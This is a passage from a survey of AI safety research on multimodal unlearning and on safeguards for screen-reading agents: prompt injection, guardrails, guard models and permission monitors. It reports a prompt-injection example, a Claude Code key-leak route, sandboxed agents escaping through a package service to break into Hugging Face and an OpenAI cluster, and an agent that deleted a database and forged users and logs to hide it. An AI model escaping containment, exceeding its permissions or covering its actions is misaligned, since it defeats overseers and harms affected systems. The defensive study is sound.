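| | Language model | 0.3%, 1.9% | 44.4%, 16.7% | 75.1% |
| | Fusion and language model | 0.1%, 2.1% | 26.4%, 11.1% | 75.1% |
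| InstructBLIP | None | 90.1%, 26.9% | 95.2%, 15.3% | 78.7% |
| | Vision encoder | 26.9%, 17.5% | 96.1%, 16.7% | 78.4% |
| | Fusion layers | 83.3%, 38.0% | 100.0%, 27.8% | 78.5% |
| | Language model | 0.4%, 0.1% | 2.8%, 2.8% | 79.7% |
| | Fusion and language model | 88.5%, 42.0% | 91.7%, 31.9% | 79.3% |
| IDEFICS | None | 76.5%, 28.5% | 100.0%, 31.9% | 23.7% |
| | Vision encoder | 50.8%, 23.9% | 100.0%, 31.9% | 23.3% |
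| | Fusion layers | 3.5%, 6.5% | 100.0%, 31.9% | 19.6% |
| | Language model | 0.0%, 10.0% | 4.2%, 1.4% | 28.5% |
| | Fusion and language model | 0.0%, 4.5% | 36.1%, 18.1% | 16.7% |

Only edits that included the language model made responses to text-only requests safer. In LLaVA and IDEFICS, these requests don't use the vision encoder or the fusion layers, so editing only those parts can't change the response. Against image attacks, editing the fusion layers alone worked well for IDEFICS, which has many more of them to train.

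Adding the fusion layers to a language-model edit helped LLaVA on typed requests but made IDEFICS worse. For InstructBLIP, the language-model edit and the combined edit gave identical results according to the paper's text, but in its table the combined edit failed almost completely, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

The results also vary a lot between runs. The language-model edit in this table uses the same setup as the earlier image-unlearning experiment, but LlamaGuard flagged 9.7% of IDEFICS's answers to typed requests in the earlier run and 1.4% in this one.

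A developer with a different goal might edit only the vision side. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that stops a model from identifying a chosen person or thing in pictures while deliberately preserving its knowledge from text. That could protect someone's privacy in photographs, but it would not stop the model from answering a typed request for weapon instructions.

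### Unlearning only the most relevant blocks

To improve transfer between modalities, Balaji and colleagues propose CrossInf, which restricts unlearning to selected blocks of the model. A block is one component of one layer, such as the part of layer 15 that computes attention queries. CrossInf needs a small set of probe examples in the other modality, but only to choose the blocks.

For each example and block, CrossInf records two numbers: the sizes of the gradients for the two LoRA matrices. If *G*<sub>forget</sub> holds these numbers for the harmful training examples and *G*<sub>probe</sub> holds them for the probes, the block's score is

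*S* = Σ |*G*<sub>probe</sub> *C*<sup>−1</sup> *G*<sub>forget</sub><sup>T</sup>|

The sum covers every pair of a probe and a training example, and *C* adjusts for how large the training gradients usually are in that block. Without this adjustment, a training example with gradient sizes (2, 1) and a probe with (1, 3) add 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 to the score. If the probe's sizes were (0.1, 0.2), the pair would add only 0.4. A high score means the probes and training examples both affect the block strongly, but not necessarily in the same direction, because the score uses only gradient sizes.

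The developer then applies unlearning to the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the others. Scoring took less than two minutes per model. The next table shows results on typed requests after image unlearning.

| Model | Blocks edited | Flagged, all blocks | Flagged, CrossInf | No refusal phrase, all blocks | No refusal phrase, CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
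| InstructBLIP | 30% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| IDEFICS | 30% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 27.8% |

CrossInf reduced the number of flagged answers but didn't make the models refuse much more often. Some of LLaVA's unflagged answers were loops, such as one that repeated the user's question seven times. These answers are safe but not very useful. LlamaGuard may also have missed some harmful answers. The 9.7-percentage-point gain for IDEFICS is only slightly larger than the 8.3-point difference between the two ordinary runs.

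On the 90 images of written requests, the flagged rate fell to zero for all three models. The paper also reports large drops in the rate of answers without a refusal phrase, to 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS. But these figures use the share of blocks that worked best for each model on this same test. With the shares in the table above, the rates were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP did worse than with ordinary unlearning.

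### Forgetting facts about 250 entities

Liu and colleagues studied facts instead of harmful requests. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, organisations and films. They kept only entities that two families of models could recognise from both a name and a picture. Each question has two versions with the same correct answer, one that names the entity and one that shows it. The test pictures differ from the training pictures.

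The study compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce true statements about the entity. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same in a more controlled way, relative to the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer false statements to true ones, and refusal training teaches it to give answers such as "I don't know".

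The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget, so lower is better. "Image" means a picture together with a text question or statement.

| Method | Train on text, test on text | Train on text, test on image | Train on image, test on image | Train on image, test on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
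| DPO, all weights | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO, all weights | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| Refusal training, all weights | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 67.2% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| DPO, LoRA | 68.5% | 79.6% | 67.1% | 74.6% |
| NPO, LoRA | 62.0% | 75.4% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 63.8% | 76.8% | 60.5% | 70.8% |

Because the two kinds of test start from different accuracies, Liu and colleagues compare relative reductions:

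1 − accuracy after / accuracy before

When NPO changed all the weights, text unlearning cut accuracy by 41.5% on text questions but only 14.0% on image questions. Image unlearning cut accuracy by 45.3% on image questions and 26.1% on text questions. Averaged over all the methods, the difference between the two question types was 21.2 percentage points for text unlearning and 12.2 for image unlearning. The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

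In one example, after text unlearning by gradient ascent, the model answered "I am not sure" when asked where Taylor Swift was born. When the question used her picture instead of her name, it answered "Reading, Pennsylvania", which is close to the correct answer, West Reading.

None of the methods removed the facts very thoroughly. Even in the best result, the model kept 45.2% accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget, while its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 80.8% to 66.1%. Rewording the questions also recovered some of the forgotten answers.

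Image unlearning can lower a model's accuracy by damaging either its recognition of the entity or its recall of the fact. Only damaged recall also lowers accuracy on questions that name the entity. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning cut accuracy from 78.0% to 9.6% on image questions, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% on text questions. The paper suggests that existing methods may only break the link between an image and the knowledge.

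### Why the two studies disagree

An important difference is that Balaji and colleagues' test images contain the words of a harmful request, while a photograph of the Eiffel Tower doesn't contain the tower's name. A model that has learned to refuse the words of a harmful request may refuse once it reads them in an image. But if text unlearning has mainly taught the model to react to the tower's name, the photograph may not trigger the same reaction.

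The targets also differ in breadth. Balaji and colleagues train the model to refuse a broad class of requests, which it can learn to recognise without forgetting any particular fact. Liu and colleagues want a model to forget thousands of specific facts about named entities. The difference between refusing and forgetting doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Liu and colleagues also tested refusal training, and it carried over to images as poorly as the other methods did.

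Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Words Before Pixels* that text works well for unlearning harmful behaviour. They converted pictures into text descriptions and tried unlearning with different mixtures of the two. Mixtures that included text suppressed unsafe answers better than images alone, though using only text could weaken the model's ability to base answers on pictures. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, LLaVA-1.5 got 0.524 with the original image-and-text examples and 0.575 with text only. Converting half of the examples to text, chosen by their gradients, raised the score to 0.847. The best mixture with randomly chosen examples reached 0.826, so mixing the two forms mattered much more than which examples were converted.

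How the model first learned the material may also matter. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma 3 model the names of 100 invented people, using either photographs or written descriptions. Names learned from photographs carried over to descriptions better than the reverse. They then trained the models to give different names, using each modality in turn.

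Unlearning a name in the modality the model had learned it from reduced accuracy by a similar proportion in both text and images. Unlearning it in the other modality reduced accuracy mostly in that modality. For example, a model that had learned a name from photographs and unlearned it through text could fail to recall the name from a description but still recall it from a photograph.

This fits Balaji and colleagues' results if their models learned harmful material mainly from text. Text unlearning would then reach both modalities, while image unlearning would leave gaps. It could also fit Liu and colleagues' results if newer models learn a lot about famous entities from captioned pictures, but neither study traces where its models' knowledge came from. The experiment with invented people also used recently added facts. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*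 that unlearning removes such facts much faster than facts from pretraining.

The age of the models seems a less likely explanation. Venhoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL retrieves facts in the same layers whether it receives a name or a picture, but they didn't test Qwen3-VL, which could work differently. If newer models do retrieve facts this way, text unlearning should carry over to pictures better in them than in LLaVA, not worse.

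Chew and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. One of them, RMU, cut LLaVA's accuracy on one type of image question from 74.9% to 4.5%, but accuracy on the matching text questions fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%. On Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% with images and from 86.3% to 83.9% with text. Another method, which combines gradient ascent with training on material to keep, greatly reduced accuracy on both image and text questions in both models. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the age of the model.

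Finally, the studies define success differently. Balaji and colleagues can count a refusal, a vague reply or a loop of nonsense as safe. Liu and colleagues test forgetting more strictly, by checking whether the model can still give a particular correct answer. They also use the same facts in both directions, so their comparison is better evidence that the direction of unlearning matters. But that comparison doesn't refute the finding that broad refusal training on text can protect against written requests in images.

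### Cutting the link to one picture

Sometimes a developer wants an edit to work in only one modality. For example, a person might not want a model to reveal private facts about them from their photograph, even if the same facts remain available to someone who already knows their name. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for this case.

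The method finds where the model first states a private fact or makes up a false one in its written reasoning. It then trains the model to make that continuation less likely and to favour one that keeps to what is visible in the picture. Other training examples help preserve the model's ordinary answers.

The table shows how much private information appeared in a Qwen2.5-VL model's reasoning, on a scale where lower is better.

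| Picture shown | Before the edit | After the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target picture | 50.28 | 7.39 | 85.3% |
| A different picture | 22.52 | 18.95 | 15.9% |
| A blank picture | 15.52 | 13.19 | 15.0% |

The edit mostly affected the target picture, as Li and colleagues intended. But afterward, the model leaked more with a blank picture than with the target one. This would be a serious weakness in a safeguard against dangerous knowledge, because a user could get around it just by leaving out the picture.

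In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a model could bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge, as could adding context to the prompt. They conclude that current methods often hide knowledge instead of fully removing it. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, so their results apply to users who can change only the input. When users have only that access, the host can add a safeguard that monitors the answer, such as SafeRI.

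## Agents that read screens and take actions

A computer-use agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until a person acts on it. The software around the model captures a screenshot of a browser or desktop and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model plans a step and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Many agents can also read a page's underlying text, open files or run commands.

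An agent that reads screens and takes actions in a loop gives developers two more places for a safeguard. They can check the content the agent reads, most of which comes from strangers. They can also set permissions that determine which of the model's proposed actions the software will carry out.

### One hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up when the town library closes on Saturday and add the time to their calendar. At the bottom of the library's page, someone has added a line in small grey print telling AI assistants to also add an event called "Buy bananas". This is prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else.

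The agent opens the page and receives a screenshot. The model reads the closing time and the page's line about bananas alongside the user's request, and nothing in this input reliably separates the user's instructions from the page's. If the model treats the line as part of its task, it plans two events instead of one, and the software types both into the calendar. The next screenshot shows the bananas event already in the calendar, so it may now look like part of the task.

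If a web page contains instructions to the agent, a filter could remove them before the model sees the page, as long as it checks images as well as text. Training could teach the model to ignore such instructions, or a second model could compare each planned action with the user's request.

Permissions are harder to use here than they look. The user asked for a calendar event, so a rule that allows calendar events also allows one about bananas. To block it, the rule would have to allow only one event, on Saturday, about the library, and someone would have to write that rule for a task the user had only just thought of.

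### How often injections succeed

Most of the detailed figures on prompt injection are about Claude. VentureBeat compared companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5's connectors to other services. Google published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.x.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the browser extension's original preview reduced this to 7.6%, and improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

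Added safeguards helped much less in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

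These results group attacks by the type of agent, not by whether the malicious words arrived as text or as an image. An agent on a graphical interface works mainly from screenshots, so Opus 4.6 probably read the words in an image. A browser agent can also read a page's text, so the Opus 4.5 figures may include attacks of both kinds.

In a restricted coding environment, where the input is mostly text, none of 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. Cross-modal leakage could explain the difference from the screen-based environment, if training on written injections carries over poorly to screenshots. But the two environments also differ in what the agent can do and where an attacker can place instructions. A fair test would give the same agent the same injected instruction once as text and once in a screenshot.

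Newer models resist prompt injection much better on their own. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for computer use, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. Attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

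Zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves some uncertainty. If the scenarios were a random sample and the true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to roughly that level. Attackers also look for methods the tests left out, rather than choosing methods at random.

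### Checking each action before it runs

Agents also fail without an attacker. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails against failures with and without an attacker. Its benchmark has 580 office scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. The agents call tools through text and receive prepared text replies, so the results don't cover screenshots.

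Naik and colleagues made the tool replies harder to handle in 182 scenarios, for example by inserting malicious instructions, returning errors or leaving out data. In one scenario, a user asks for all their recent orders, and the tool returns three orders but gives the total as five. A good agent reports the mismatch and doesn't invent the two missing orders.

Before each tool call, three guardrails check whether its arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is relevant. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

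Naik and colleagues compared this with adding safety instructions to the system prompt. The table shows the change in overall score for four of the six models.

| Agent's model | With safety instructions | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 points | +2.8 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

Guardrails outperformed instructions for all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, but most failures remained. In a closer analysis of one agent based on Opus 4.5, adding guardrails led it to pass 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed (19.9%) and fail two of the 429 it had passed. The net gain was 28 scenarios, or 4.8 points, somewhat below the figure in the table.

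The benchmark may also favour these guardrails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran them, helped write the scenarios and expected tool calls, and judged the results. The guardrails could therefore have improved scores partly by steering agents towards what Sonnet would have done. The judge's agreement with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases doesn't rule this out.

The score also reflects reliability more than resistance to attack. Every model's most common mistake was omitting a necessary tool call, which accounted for nearly half of Opus 4.5's failures. Longer tasks were also harder. Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on tasks that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2 on those that needed seven.

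### Training a guard on whole runs

Some harm only becomes visible over several steps. Reading a configuration file and contacting a server are each ordinary actions, but together they may leak a password. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore trained guard models on complete trajectories, each containing the user's request, the agent's messages, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. The trajectories are text, so the guards read command outputs and file contents but not screenshots.

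An automated search of 110 papers gave Feng and colleagues 28 categories of risk and 32 attack methods. They turned these into 7,308 tasks of two to five steps, ran them with a computer-use agent called OpenClaw, and labelled each run safe or unsafe. They kept runs in which the agent refused or gave up, because these show the same threat without the harm. Training minimises the average loss over *n* runs:

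(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*G*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a whole run, *G*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the guard's verdict and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label. Individual steps have no labels, so the guard has to learn which combinations of steps are dangerous. Feng and colleagues then examined its mistakes on held-out runs, generated more tasks of the kinds it got wrong, and trained it again.

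The next table shows results on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by computer-use agents, with GPT-5.5 controlling the agent.

| Guard | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Seven existing guard models, average | 38.79% | 20.17% |
| AgentDoG, the most accurate of the seven | 65.02% | 60.51% |
| GPT-5.4 with judging instructions | 74.14% | 85.13% |
| Three BraveGuard models, average | 82.38% | 90.94% |

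The paper's main result is a rise from 38.79% to 82.38%, but the 38.79% is an average that includes guards built for chat, some of which caught almost no unsafe runs. The lead over GPT-5.4 is only about eight points.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most of the runs were unsafe. The published rates imply that 195 of the 263 runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run would have scored 74.1%, the same as GPT-5.4. The rates also imply that the three BraveGuard models each wrongly flagged between 26 and 32 of the 68 safe runs. Those runs came from tasks meant to provoke harm, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, a guard with this error rate seems better suited to choosing runs for review than to stopping an agent by itself.

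The repeated training seems to help. A guard trained on tasks from a fixed list of threats reached 58.34% accuracy. Adding threats from recent research raised this to 74.82%, and adding tasks based on the guard's mistakes raised it to 83.65%. On a second benchmark, whose records have a different format, BraveGuard scored 86.4%, slightly below AgentDoG's 87.6%. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, released 10,796 recorded runs of a research assistant, with and without defences. These runs could help test such guards on another kind of agent.

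In these tests, the guard judged a run after it had ended, when any damage would already have happened. Feng and colleagues suggest using it to monitor an agent as it runs. The guard would then have to judge unfinished runs, in which the harmful combination might not have appeared yet.

### Permissions that don't depend on the model's judgement

The guardrails and BraveGuard both rely on a language model to decide whether something looks wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other organisations, argues that authorization shouldn't depend on a model's interpretation.

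As in the library example, the model reads trusted instructions and untrusted data together. Persistent attackers have repeatedly got past training and markers meant to separate the two. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, which can request access to a file but can't grant it. Software outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks each action the model proposes against a written policy, which a web page can't change even if it influences the model.

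This works only under certain conditions. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, so an agent looking up library hours might have access to the calendar but not to email. Every route to the calendar must pass through the monitor, including commands typed into a terminal. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor or its policy.

One of the paper's eleven real cases shows how easily a policy can leave a gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for a simple network test. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys through that test.

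Permissions are also useful when there is no attacker. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, describe a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide it. A monitor could have blocked the deletion without knowing why the agent attempted it. Ng and colleagues also want the surrounding software to require evidence that a task is complete, such as a fresh test run, instead of relying on the agent's claim. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined had a documented check of this kind. Such checks could catch some of the skipped steps that were common in GuardianAgentBench.

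Access rules don't control what an agent does with information once it has read it. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data, such as "private" or "from the web", and tracking them. An ordinary program can keep its variables apart, but a language model mixes everything in its input. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries every label that any input had:

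labels(output) = labels(input<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ labels(input<sub>*n*</sub>)

After the agent has read the user's calendar and the library's page, everything it writes counts as both private and untrusted. A strict policy would then stop it from filling in the library's booking form, even if the user asked it to. Microsoft's FIDES, one attempt to make this approach practical, uses information-flow control to block prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

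### Whether robust models are enough

The position paper defends using a separate permission system even if models learn to ignore nearly all injections. It accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that natural-language requests are ambiguous, that a model's behaviour can vary between runs, and that even a model with fixed behaviour may fail on a new input. Adding a guard model doesn't remove the risk, because attackers can optimise against the model and the guard separately and then combine the results, and the two may make the same mistakes.

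The success rate of single attempts to attack Claude fell from 17.8% to 0.43% within a few months, which suggests that attacks became considerably harder. The paper therefore overstates its case when it says that attackers always seem to succeed without much more effort. But even a low average rate is a serious risk when one success could empty a bank account, especially if attackers can try again on thousands of users.

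Permissions are most useful when the dangerous action is easy to name and rarely needed, such as paying a new recipient. They help least when the wrong action closely resembles the right one, as with the bananas. In those cases, the system still depends mostly on the model understanding what the user wanted.

### Whether capable agents will escape anyway

An agent that is good at finding software flaws may find them in the system meant to contain it. The position paper first appeared in May 2026, and a later version discusses a case from that July. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, with some model-level safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained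 administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

The paper attributes this to its principles being applied incompletely. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf, so not every route was checked. The service also let agents leave data for one another and gave them broader network access than they needed to download packages.

This explains the failure well but only partly answers the objection. Almost any escape will look like a missing check in hindsight, but the developer has to find the gap before the agent does. More capable agents will probably search for gaps more thoroughly. However, the incident doesn't show how containment performs alongside a model's full safeguards, because OpenAI had turned some of them off.

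Written policies do have an advantage when a developer repairs them. Let *A*<sub>old</sub> be the set of actions that the old policy allows and *A*<sub>new</sub> the set that the repaired one allows. If

*A*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>old</sub>

then everything the old policy blocked is still blocked, provided the monitor works correctly. Retraining a model gives no such guarantee, because fixing one weakness may create another.

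### The cost in usefulness

A restriction that blocks a dangerous action may also block a useful one. An agent that must never follow instructions from a web page can't learn to use a new tool from its online manual. The position paper suggests controlled exceptions, which might let the agent follow signed documentation for one purpose or release one private detail to one site. But a signature identifies who wrote the documentation without showing that it's safe to follow.

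Someone also has to write the policy. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance because its purpose is fairly fixed, but an agent's task can change mid-conversation. A language model could translate each request into a formal policy, but a mistranslation would bring back the problem the policy was meant to solve. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, no automatic check can be certain that the policy matches the request, and the paper leaves this as an open research problem.

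Asking the user to approve each doubtful action avoids the translation, but people may approve prompts they don't understand. They also lose much of the benefit of an agent if they have to watch it work.

The available evidence doesn't show how large these drawbacks would be. GuardianAgentBench's guardrails spoiled only two of 429 successful scenarios, but they gave advice and allowed another try rather than enforcing a fixed policy. The position paper relies on case studies and doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks its stricter controls would block.

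That number matters for security as well as convenience, because users may switch off permissions that interrupt too much ordinary work. Permissions against prompt injection mainly protect the person using the agent, so users do have a reason to keep them on, even when running an open-weight model at home.
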